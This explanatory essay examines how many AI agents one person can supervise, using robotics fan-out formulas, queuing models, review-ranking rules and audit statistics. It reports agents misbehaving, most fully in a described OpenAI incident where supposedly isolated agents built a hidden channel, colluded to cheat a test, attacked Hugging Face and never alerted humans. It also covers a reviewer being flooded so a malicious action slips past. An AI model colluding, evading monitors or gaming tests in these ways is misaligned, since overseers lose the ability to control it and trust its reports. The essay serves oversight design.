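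Garicano's model assumes that workers know which problems they can't solve, which is a dangerous assumption about agents. An agent that never asks has a *q* of zero, so the formula implies that one person can supervise infinitely many copies of it, no matter how much damage they do. On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex asked far fewer of the necessary questions than Claude Opus 4.6. By this formula, one person could supervise far more copies of GPT-5.3-Codex, even though that model solved far fewer of the tasks. The formula gives an upper limit on how many agents a supervisor can help, but it leaves out the mistakes agents make without asking for help.

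Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs have since added AI to the model. In their version, AI agents can be the workers or the experts who help them, and autonomous agents mainly benefit the most knowledgeable people.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers worked on the same question in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with a robot before leaving it. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate at once.

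Suppose an AI agent can work for 20 minutes between contacts with its supervisor, and each contact takes four minutes. While the first agent works alone, the supervisor has time for 20 ÷ 4 = 5 others. Counting the first one as well gives

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 6.

The engineer Mary Cummings and her colleagues added waiting time to the formula. If each contact includes another four minutes that the supervisor can't use for anything else, perhaps because a log is slow to load, the contact takes eight minutes and the fan-out falls to 20 ÷ 8 + 1, or 3.5.

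In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide the time a robot is active by the interaction time. The "plus one" then applies only if the robot keeps working during the interaction. A car keeps moving while the driver steers, but an agent waiting for approval is idle, so it is active for only 20 minutes of each cycle and its fan-out is 5. The supervisor in the example can still look after six agents, but on average only five of them are working.

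Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. The three types of robot had the same controls. Paid students in the first trials often didn't try hard, so the researchers switched to races between eight people for cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots available, and the table shows how many were active on average.

| Type of robot | 35% of the maze blocked | 22% of the maze blocked |
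|---|---:|---:|
| Stops at the first obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around obstacles it can detect | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The planning robots stayed active longest after each command, and people kept more of them running at once than the other two types. Dividing active time by fan-out gave nearly the same interaction time for all three types, as the formula predicts. People also ran more robots in an easier maze, so a company can't assume that a number measured on simple tasks will hold for hard ones.

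In another race, a smaller display forced people to scroll, which reduced the number of planning robots they kept active from 5.1 to 4.0. People also kept fewer robots active when the robots moved faster, because each one reached its next obstacle sooner. The number of active bouncing robots fell from 4.4 at the slowest speed to 1.6 at the fastest. A faster AI agent may likewise need its supervisor more often, even if it makes no more mistakes per action.

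The formula is too optimistic in at least two ways. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by letting robots run alone until they got stuck, which took much longer than people actually left them alone. People redirected robots before they got stuck, and gave them short goals because they didn't trust them with long ones. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore separate how long a robot can manage alone from how long a person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit, but people's estimates also affect how many robots they supervise. In their experiment, the two most common models both overestimated fan-out.

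Interaction time also grows with the number of robots. It includes choosing which robot to attend to next and remembering what it was doing, as well as solving the problem and giving a command. If each agent under supervision adds 15 seconds to every four-minute contact, the span in the example falls from six to a little under five.

These races measured how many robots people kept moving, but not safety, because the robots couldn't crash. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) starts from neglect tolerance, which describes how a robot's performance changes while its operator is busy elsewhere. To get a neglect time from this, the company has to decide what performance it will accept. The agent cleaning up the database might make steady progress for 20 minutes without attention, but if it must never delete a table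 somebody needs, its neglect time ends at the first such deletion.

### Waiting for the supervisor

Fan-out assumes that agents need attention one after another at convenient times. In practice, two may need it at once, and the supervisor may have nothing to do ten minutes later. RAND's *Application of queuing theory to the "span of control"* treats the supervisor as the server in a waiting line, like a cashier in a shop.

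Suppose a supervisor takes three minutes per exception on average and can therefore handle 20 an hour. If exceptions arrive at random and the time they take also varies at random, the average time in hours from arrival to decision is

1 ÷ (number the supervisor can handle per hour − number that arrive per hour).

| Exceptions per hour | Supervisor busy | Average time to a decision |
|---:|---:|---:|
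| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes |

When exceptions rise from 10 an hour to 18, each one takes five times as long. The supervisor still has six free minutes an hour and might not feel overloaded.

An agent that stops for an answer can't raise another exception until the answer arrives, so the line can't grow without limit. The next table applies this to the agents from the fan-out example, with random times that average 20 minutes of work and four minutes of the supervisor's attention.

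| Agents | Working at any moment | Average stop per exception | Supervisor free |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2.4 | 5.5 minutes | 53% |
| 6 | 4.0 | 9.7 minutes | 19% |
| 10 | 4.9 | 20.7 minutes | 2% |

With six agents, random timing reduces the number at work from five to four. Adding four more agents puts less than one more to work and uses up nearly all of the supervisor's free time. In simulated teams of operators and robots, leaving some spare capacity also led to better results than running at or near the maximum.

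A long queue for the supervisor's attention mainly delays work if every agent in it has stopped. It is more dangerous if it contains warnings about agents that are still running, because they can do more damage before the supervisor responds. A company that relies on such warnings needs a less busy supervisor than one that relies on approval requests, where the agent waits for an answer.

Sharing the work also shortens the wait. Ten supervisors who draw from one line of 180 exceptions an hour are each as busy as a supervisor who handles 18 an hour alone, but they reach a decision in about five minutes on average instead of 30. However, a supervisor who picks up somebody else's agent has to learn what it was doing. If that raises the average time per exception from three minutes to three and a half, each hour brings 630 minutes of work, but the ten supervisors have only 600 minutes between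 them, so the line keeps growing.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Wilmers and colleagues studied how much agent work employees direct at Anthropic, a company that uses agents heavily. They report that in August 2026, agents that employees had started themselves worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one.

These ratios don't mean that each employee watched six agents at once. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the agent hours include subagents (agents started by other agents) and exclude waits longer than 30 minutes. The study assumes a 40-hour week for each employee, so a ratio of six means 240 agent hours a week, equivalent to about 1.4 agents running nonstop. The researchers' ratio is equivalent to about 4.5.

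Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. Elapsed time probably includes nights and weekends, so the figure may not reflect a severe shortage of attention. An employee who works 40 hours a week is off work for 76% of the week. Even if they answered instantly at work, an agent could wait for all of that time if the session stayed open and the agent always needed something after hours.

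It is also unclear how much the waiting costs. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent is much cheaper than an idle engineer. A company that tries to eliminate the waiting could also end up with supervisors who approve requests without reading them.

The reading estimates are better evidence of how little of the work people can check. Hochstein gives the time that one person would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute:

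| Department | Hours of reading |
|---|---:|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours, too few for one engineer to read all the output. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would get through about 2% of it, and would depend on a trigger or summary to pick out the right 2%.

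Employees have responded by managing agents more and working alongside them less. The share of interactive Claude sessions devoted to what the study calls meta-work, such as planning for other agents and building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%. It was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%. A classifier produced these figures from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so they are rough estimates and don't measure hours.

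So far, the extra work doesn't seem to have made the code worse by ordinary measures. Commits (saved sets of code changes) per engineer were 5.1 times as high as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written code from the same person, month and folder, and found no difference in how often somebody later deleted or reversed it. But these measures count a harmless rewrite and a disaster equally, and an engineer may reverse a bad change long after the damage is done. The results also come from one fast-growing company that makes the agents it is studying and has not released the underlying data.

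Anthropic reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default. If the agents in the fan-out example could safely work nine times as long, one supervisor could handle 46 of them instead of six. But Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding, usually has three or four sessions open. He is only one user, and he may not have enough work for 46 agents. The longer runs also show only that the agent stops less often, while neglect time depends on whether its work is still acceptable when nobody has checked it.

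### Anaesthetists and driverless taxis

Medicine offers rare evidence that links the number of tasks one person supervises to serious harm. In many US hospitals, an anaesthetist supervises several operations at once, while a nurse anaesthetist or a trainee stays with each patient. *Anesthesiologist staffing ratio tied to mortality, morbidity* (Mathias, 2022) describes a study by Burns and colleagues at the University of Michigan, who examined the records of 578,815 adult patients at 23 hospitals. They grouped patients by the average number of overlapping operations their anaesthetist was covering, then compared how many in each group died within 30 days or had a major complication.

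| Overlapping operations | Death or major complication |
|---|---:|
| More than one, up to two | 5.06% |
| More than two, up to three | 5.25% |
| More than three, up to four | 5.75% |

The difference between the first and last rows is about seven patients in every 1,000. Burns and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals, but they didn't assign the ratios at random. Hospitals may stretch their anaesthetists on days when other staff are overworked too, and that could explain some of the harm.

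The figure of three doesn't carry over directly to supervising AI agents. An agent can often pause until its supervisor is free, while an operation can't pause when the anaesthetist is in another room. But each patient has a trained person at the bedside who can recognise trouble and call for help, and agents are much less reliable at that. The study is most useful as a warning that harm can be hard to detect. The rates were so close together that a single hospital that gave each anaesthetist more operations to supervise for a month would probably have noticed nothing.

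Driverless taxis have much higher ratios. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one for every 43 cars, although some would have been parked or charging. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty, so an assistant had less than two minutes per ride on average.

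Waymo can work with this ratio because its assistants answer questions and give advice rather than drive. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a special team in the United States may move a stopped vehicle. Each car's journey is also largely independent of the others, so an assistant can handle one request without knowing what the rest of the fleet is doing. If a request takes two minutes, the fan-out formula implies that each car would have to drive for 84 minutes between requests for one assistant to supervise 43 cars.

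The ratio Waymo disclosed doesn't establish that its practice is safe. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven driverless vehicle companies in 2026, found that the delay between vehicles and remote staff varied by company, and that the companies seemed to set their own limits for what was dangerous. All seven said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. A supervisor with 43 cars can evidently give bad advice as well as miss a request for help.

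### Fewer agents for riskier work

The people in Anthropic's article about auto mode supervise more closely when the stakes are higher. Zhou goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks every action by hand when a session can change live infrastructure. Each of them is in effect supervising one agent at those times.

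Careful checks take longer, so one person can supervise fewer agents. Suppose one contact in 20 concerns a table with no backup, and the supervisor spends 30 minutes asking other departments whether they need it. The average contact then takes 5.3 minutes instead of four, and the fan-out falls from 6 to 4.8. If every contact needed that much checking, the fan-out would fall to 1.7.

The cost of a missed mistake matters even more. A supervisor who earns $60 an hour costs $20 per agent hour when supervising three agents and $10 when supervising six. Suppose the agents attempt one harmful deletion in every 1,000 hours of work, and a supervisor with three agents catches 17% of them. If each harmful deletion costs $50,000, the supervisor prevents $8.50 of harm per agent hour. Switching to six agents saves $10 per agent hour, so the company would save money overall even if the supervisor then caught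 nothing.

If the deletion would take down a live service and cost $5 million, a drop of 0.2 percentage points in the catch rate cancels the $10 saving. Watching six agents instead of three is very likely to distract a person enough to cause that drop. The company could have one supervisor watch many agents that work on copies and backed-up files, and assign the agent on the live database to someone who has little else to watch.

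## How to divide attention among many agents

A supervisor with one agent only has to decide whether a check is worth making, but a supervisor with many agents may have several exceptions worth checking at once and time for only some of them.

### Ranking by loss averted per minute

The supervisor should rank reviews by the expected loss each would avert per minute, then work down the list until time runs out. Suppose reviewing a table deletion would avert $240 on average, but takes 30 minutes because the supervisor has to call other departments. There are also six requests to change access permissions, and reviewing each would avert $60 on average and take five minutes. The permission changes should come first, even though each review averts less, because they avert $12 per minute, compared with $8 for the deletion. In half an hour, the supervisor can avert $360 by reviewing the six changes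 or $240 by reviewing the deletion.

The calculation should include only what the supervisor gains by reviewing the exception now instead of later. If two actions would do the same damage, the supervisor should therefore usually review a warning about a running agent before a request from an agent waiting for approval.

The threshold is the value of the last exception the supervisor has time to review. Everything below it goes unreviewed, even if a review would be worth more than the supervisor's pay for that time. So in the rule for a single action, *c* must include the value of the review the supervisor gives up. Six minutes of a supervisor's time may cost $6 in wages, but if reviewing another exception in those six minutes would avert a $240 loss, spending them elsewhere costs $240.

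### From five agents to a hundred

Suppose each agent takes 100 actions an hour, and a trigger flags 2% of them as medium risk and 0.2% as high risk. Each agent then raises two medium-risk flags an hour and one high-risk flag every five hours. The supervisor can review ten flags an hour, or one every six minutes. Reviewing a flag prevents an average loss of $12 if it is medium risk and $240 if it is high risk, which is $2 and $40 per minute of review. If the supervisor earns $1 per minute, both kinds are worth reviewing.

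| Agents | Medium-risk flags per hour | High-risk flags per hour | Medium-risk flags reviewed | High-risk flags reviewed | Threshold per minute | Loss averted per hour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 | $2 | $348 |
| 20 | 40 | 4 | 6 | 4 | $2 | $1,032 |
| 50 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | $40 | $2,400 |
| 100 | 200 | 20 | 0 | 10 | $40 | $2,400 |

With five agents, the supervisor can review 10 of the 11 flags. With 50, the high-risk flags take up the whole hour, so a medium-risk action that the supervisor would have reviewed with five agents goes ahead unreviewed, although it is just as dangerous. With 100 agents, half of the high-risk flags also go unreviewed. The supervisor prevents no more loss than with 50 agents, although the potential loss has doubled.

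The threshold jumps from $2 to $40 because the example has only two kinds of flag. With a wider range of risks, it would rise more gradually as the company added agents.

Some hours will also be busier than these averages. If high-risk flags arrive at random, 50 agents will raise more than ten of them in about 42% of hours, while 30 agents will do so in about 4%. In this example, a company that wants prompt review of nearly every high-risk flag should therefore assign each supervisor no more than about 30 agents.

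Ranking helps only if the supervisor skips the lower-ranked flags. In one of his simulations, Turan hid a malicious action among routine ones. When the system sent 88% of the routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it sent 26%, the reviewer kept catching the malicious action until there were about 100 routine ones. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way. A single malfunctioning agent could cause the same problem by accident if it raised hundreds of flags.

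### When there are too many high-risk flags

If a company with 100 agents made every high-risk action wait for review, and its supervisor could release only ten actions an hour, about 50 agents would be stopped at any moment, for an average of five hours each. The company would get the work of only 50 agents unless the stopped agents had something else to do while they waited.

Hiring a second supervisor would clear the high-risk flags and avert another $2,400 in losses an hour. Reviewing the 200 medium-risk flags would take 20 more supervisors, each of whom would avert $120 in losses an hour for $60 in wages. That margin depends heavily on the estimate that each review averts $12 in losses. If the true figure is $5, each of the 20 supervisors would cost $10 an hour more than they save.

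The company could also let only 30 of the agents do high-risk work, which would cut the high-risk flags to about six an hour. The other 70 would need useful work that doesn't require the same access. But if the company moved the other 70 agents' high-risk work to the 30, the number of flags would stay the same.

When an action can't be undone, the best default is for the agent to wait for a supervisor. A shortage of supervisors then causes delays instead of damage, and the company can use the length of the delays to decide whether to hire more supervisors or restrict more agents.

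### Sending people to robots

Robotics researchers developed methods for this kind of problem before companies ran large groups of AI agents. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) considers delivery robots that sometimes get stuck and need one of a few human operators. Finding the exact best allocation soon becomes impractical as robots are added, because a computer has to consider every combination of the robots' states. If each robot can be in 15 states, four robots have about 50,000 combinations and 25 robots have more than 10²⁹.

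Dahiya and colleagues treated the task as a restless bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player can choose only a few machines at a time, and the others keep changing while nobody plays them. A common shortcut is to calculate a number called the Whittle index for each robot separately:

1. Imagine that every minute of an operator's attention has a price.
2. Find the price at which helping the robot now and leaving it alone would have the same expected cost, including later costs. This price is the robot's index.
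3. Send the available operators to the robots with the highest indexes, ignoring any that are zero or below.

The index resembles loss averted per minute, but it also accounts for what may happen to the robot later. It works only if raising the benefit required to justify an operator's time never turns a robot that operators should leave alone into one they should help. Dahiya and colleagues derived conditions that guarantee this.

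In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the method performed within about 13% of the optimum. In larger simulations, with up to 25 robots, it beat the other practical methods tested. The worst method was to help only robots that were already stuck, which is the closest to waiting for an exception. The index let an operator help a robot before it got stuck. A supervisor with time to spare may likewise do better to check an agent that is about to change a live database than to wait for an alarm.

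*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended the problem to robots that learn from the help they receive. All the robots run the same control program, which gets new training data each time a person steers one of them. Software gives every robot a priority score and sends each free person to the highest-scoring robot that has no help. The person stays for a minimum time to avoid constant switching. The proposed version ranks stuck robots first, then robots that are uncertain what to do, then robots likely to get stuck. Early in training, however, it leaves stuck robots idle so that people can teach the others.

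Hoque and colleagues measured the result as

return on human effort = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + human time spent helping).

If ten people supervise 100 robots that complete 510 tasks with 50 units of help, the return is 0.1 × 510 ÷ 51, or 1. Completing the same tasks with half the help would roughly double the return.

With 100 simulated robots and ten simulated supervisors, the method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. Its advantage was small in a test with four real robot arms and two people. Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of simulated supervisors and found that a single supervisor could not reset robots as fast as they failed. On two walking tasks, ten supervisors gave the highest return, and 50 supervisors achieved little more than 25 did.

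This measure is a poor guide to supervising AI agents because it rewards completed tasks and ignores damage. A stuck robot is idle, so helping it first gets more work done. A supervisor who helped stuck agents first might restart one while another was deleting the invoice table. Restarting unreliable agents quickly also gives them more chances to fail. Hoque and colleagues suspect this happened on their hardest task, turning a cube in a robotic hand, where their method led to more resets than the alternatives.

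When they later tested the robots on that task, those helped at random succeeded 7,360 times, compared with 6,033 for those helped in order of priority. Ranking can evidently work less well than choosing at random if the scores measure the wrong thing.

### AI reviewers, batches and random checks

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by limiting how often an agent may interrupt its user. An AI reviewer first checks each question against some of the evidence and the remaining question budget, then approves, replaces or blocks it. This review saves the user's attention, but it can't stop a harmful action that the agent takes without asking, because the agent's actions and final answers skip it. A company that sets such a budget should exempt approval requests for irreversible actions. Otherwise, an agent could use up its budget on questions about file names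 and be unable to ask before deleting a database.

An AI reviewer could also screen flagged actions before a person sees them. With 30 agents, the supervisor in the earlier example has time each hour for all six high-risk flags but only four of the 60 medium-risk ones. If an AI reviewer screened those 60 and passed on three, the supervisor would have time for all nine remaining flags. If those three included 90% of the harmful actions among the 60, the supervisor would see that 90% instead of about 7%.

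The reviewer can't recover harmful actions that the trigger missed, and it misses some itself. If the trigger flags 90% of harmful actions and the reviewer forwards 90% of those, only 81% reach the supervisor. The loss could be much greater if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the agents. If an agent tries to delete old invoices because its model classifies them as useless, a second copy of that model may well approve the deletion. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, the same model proposes questions and reviews them. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) raises the related problem of how a less capable supervisor, human or machine, can oversee a more capable system.

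Reviewing similar requests in a batch saves time without leaving any out. If the supervisor needs six minutes for the first of ten similar medium-risk requests and one minute for each of the others, the batch takes 15 minutes instead of 60. The loss averted per minute of review rises from $2 to $8, so the batch moves up the ranking. But a supervisor may approve all ten without noticing that one is different. Software should group requests by what they would change and point out any differences. Batching suits approval requests better than warnings, because actions awaiting approval can do no harm while the batch fills up.

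A supervisor needs to set aside time for random checks of low-risk work, because the ranking would never select it. Such a check prevents almost no loss on average, but it can reveal a problem that the trigger misses. In the example, fifty agents take 5,000 actions an hour, and 4,890 of those actions have no flag. If 1% of the unflagged actions were harmful, a supervisor who checked one at random each hour and always recognised harm would have a 33% chance of finding a harmful action in a 40-hour week. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 300 checks, or seven and a half weeks.

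Making one random check an hour also means reviewing one fewer high-risk flag, which costs $240 in this example. An AI reviewer could check a much larger sample for less money. The supervisor should still check some of the actions that the AI reviewer marks as safe, in case it misses the same problems as the trigger.

### When agents fail together

Both robot methods assume that one robot's failure has no effect on another's. This assumption matters a great deal for the supervisor's workload. Suppose each of 50 agents has a 1% chance of going wrong in any hour. If the failures are independent, five or more agents will go wrong in the same hour about once every 7,000 hours. If the failures have a common cause, such as a bad instruction that every agent receives, all 50 will go wrong in the same hour about once every 100 hours. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a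 supervisor who can review ten flags an hour could not keep up when all 50 agents fail at once.

In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, large numbers of agents acted together instead of independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation group METR, describes a cybersecurity test in which the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together on ways to cheat the test, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

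Some of the similarity in the agents' behavior came from similar circumstances. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, which gave them the same reason to cheat. They also ran on a small number of models, and two agents seem to have independently invented the same system of mailboxes within about five hours. Communication then spread the behavior. Of 533 agents already using the shared channel before the attack, over 90% soon joined in. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned that it should continue partly because its peers were taking part.

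A supervisor can't count on such agents to report one another. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent tried to. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking the platform.

METR looked only at agents that used the channel, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that nine in ten agents would join any attack. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and it describes them as often unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope. The incident is still strong evidence against assuming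 that agents will fail independently, especially when they share a model, a goal and a place to leave messages.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team can also produce a harmful result even when each agent does its own part as instructed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

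With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points each with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and five points or less with two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how safely a team will work from tests of a single agent, or from the team's results on a different task.

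Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents leave a problem to others in the group. The teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, so they discovered harm less often. They were also less likely to try to fix the harm they did discover. These three differences accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task, but the link was weaker on the news task. The model that labelled these behaviors also had access to each program's performance, which could have influenced its labels.

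The table shows how many more sepsis cases the programs caught, on average, than those of an ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Team with a group chat | 13 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 |
| Single agent | 24 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 |
| Team with a safety lead and a specification | 32 |

One of the eight programmers, the safety lead, was responsible for the safety of the complete program and could change any file. Combining a safety lead with a specification was the most reliable arrangement across models and tasks. Neither having the agents review one another's work nor making every agent responsible for safety closed the gap on the sepsis task.

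Requiring the programmers to report safety concerns to the manager also failed to close it. This form of management by exception within a team probably failed because agents that never test the complete program have few concerns to report.

The study used only Claude models, and its safety score does not account for any drawbacks of the extra treatment. Naming a safety lead is still an easy precaution, and it gives the supervisor one agent to question instead of nine. But the lead runs on the same model as the others, so a person should also check the combined result before anyone uses it.

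### When to interrupt the whole group

A supervisor should interrupt the group when the likely cause of a problem affects more than one agent. A good sign of such a cause is several agents taking the same unusual action. In the example of 50 independent agents, each with a 1% chance of going wrong in an hour, an alarm that sounds when five go wrong in the same hour would give a false alarm about once in three years of 40-hour weeks. If the company tracked 50 kinds of unusual action, it would get a false alarm about every three and a half weeks. Harmless common causes, such as a network failure, would add more. *Agent-Native Applications* similarly proposes starting a human review when a pattern such as unusual behavior or rising costs appears across the whole system.

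Pausing a group can be cheap. Suppose ten minutes of idle time costs $1 per agent, and the supervisor's time costs $10. Pausing 50 agents then costs $60. If there is a 1% chance that the pattern has a harmful cause, the pause is worthwhile if it would prevent more than $6,000 in harm from that cause, or $120 per agent. The supervisor may also be able to deal with all 50 agents by finding a single cause.

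If agents that are supposed to be separate are communicating, the supervisor has reason to stop them all, even if each message looks harmless. In the OpenAI incident, the agent that started the main channel passed its notes to another agent with more time left, so stopping only the first one might have changed little. Activity fell sharply after a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR identified in the attack. METR does not know why they stopped. The attack was also failing to produce what the agents wanted, which may have contributed to the fall in activity. The supervisor should also close the shared channel and cancel any shared passwords, since new agents could otherwise pick up the work.

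If the problem is in how the agents' work fits together, the supervisor should stop the release of the combined result and let unrelated work continue. If an agent goes wrong because of something specific to its task, such as a damaged file that no other agent uses, the supervisor only needs to interrupt that agent.

Suppose the company has 50 agents cleaning up 50 customer databases, all instructed to remove unused data. One asks to delete a table of old invoices, and the supervisor learns that the accountants need it. Refusing the request saves only that table, and the other 49 agents may also treat old invoices as unused because they have the same instruction. The supervisor should therefore pause deletions in all 50 databases and correct the instruction before deletions resume.

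## How to tell whether interventions reach the consequential actions

The company's records list every time a supervisor stepped in, but they don't distinguish harmful actions that nobody stopped from harmless ones. The supervisor who pauses 50 agents over one invoice table has probably saved several other tables, but the company still doesn't know how many tables its agents deleted before anyone noticed.

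### What usage records show

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used two sets of records. The first came from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session and see when the user interrupts. The second was a sample of 998,481 tool uses by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. This sample covers many more kinds of work but shows only individual actions, because Anthropic can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into a session. Claude classified the reasons for interruptions and the risk of each action. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but privacy limits kept its staff from reading the customers' records.

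As users gain experience, they interrupt about 9% of turns, up from 5%, and use full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, up from roughly 20%. Anthropic says that experienced users may be shifting to active monitoring, but that they may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and that Claude Code's default at the time pushed new users towards approving each action.

The table shows the most common reasons for interrupting, from a sample of 500,000 interruptions.

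| Reason | Share of interruptions |
|---|---:|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deployment | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

None of these categories is about preventing damage, but the list covers only about two thirds of interruptions, so rarer reasons could include it.

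Work can also improve as interventions become less frequent. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent may have needed less help, but Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and an agent can complete a task while damaging something else.

The study can't show whether people interrupted the dangerous actions. Its estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible comes from the customers' agents, but its interruption rates come from Claude Code, so the two can't be matched. Even if they could be, irreversibility wouldn't identify the dangerous actions, because many irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are harmless.

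Suppose two supervisors each oversee 1,000 turns, ten of which contain a harmful action, and each interrupts 90 turns. The first stops eight of the ten harmful actions. The second interrupts whenever the agent seems slow, and stops about one by chance. Both have an interruption rate of 9%, so the rate alone can't show which supervisor stops more harmful actions. Cursor's finding that Auto-review interrupts the user in about 7% of chats has the same limitation.

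### The share of avoidable loss

What the company needs to know is how much of the avoidable loss its interventions averted. For each harmful action *i*, let *Lᵢ* be the loss that a timely intervention could have prevented, and *sᵢ* the share of it that the supervisor did prevent. Then

share of avoidable loss averted = Σ *sᵢLᵢ* ÷ Σ *Lᵢ*.

*sᵢ* is 0 if the supervisor misses the action, or if the agent accepts a refusal and then does the same damage another way. It is 1 if the supervisor stops the action and nothing else goes wrong, and between 0 and 1 if the supervisor stops a deletion halfway. The company should subtract any damage the interventions caused, such as a database left inconsistent by a badly timed stop.

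In the first example of catches and misses, the supervisor stopped three of five harmful actions, a catch rate of 60%. Suppose four of the five would have cost $500 each and the other $50,000. If the supervisor missed the expensive one, the interventions averted $1,500 of the $52,000 in potential losses, or 3%. If the expensive one was among the three catches, the interventions averted $51,000, or 98%.

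The fraction's numerator and denominator are both hard to observe. The denominator includes losses from actions that nobody stopped, and perhaps nobody noticed. The numerator depends on what the agent would have done without the intervention. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of errors that escape review. This is a good starting point, but it weights all errors equally, so a misspelled name counts as much as a lost database.

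### Random checks of work that nobody escalated

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions in a month. The trigger escalates 500 of them to a supervisor, who finds 20 harmful ones and stops them. The company knows of 20 catches and no misses, so its catch rate appears to be 100%. It then has someone check a random sample of 1,000 of the other actions.

| | Actions | Checked | Harmful actions found | Estimated harmful actions |
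|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Escalated | 500 | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| Not escalated | 99,500 | 1,000 | 2 | 199 |

Two harmful actions in 1,000 is 0.2%, or 199 in 99,500. Adding the 20 that the supervisor stopped gives a total of about 219 harmful actions by the company's agents, so the catch rate was about 9%.

Overall accuracy would hide this, as in the earlier example, because 99.8% of the actions were either harmless or stopped.

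The estimate of 199 misses is rough because it is based on only two discovered misses. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 misses to about 720, which means a catch rate between 3% and 45%. That range still excludes the 100% suggested by the company's records.

Some unescalated actions may be harmful even if a random check finds none. If a share *p* of them is harmful, the chance that *n* random checks find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after *n* clean checks the company can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below 3/*n*. With 1,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.3%, which still allows nearly 300 missed harmful actions and a catch rate as low as 6%. To establish a catch rate of 90%, the company would have to show that it missed at most two, which would require checking about 63,000 of the 99,500 unescalated actions and finding no harmful ones.

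Auditing a small sample works well only when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of the audited work fails. At a failure rate of 0.2%, it takes about 2,300 audits to have the same chance.

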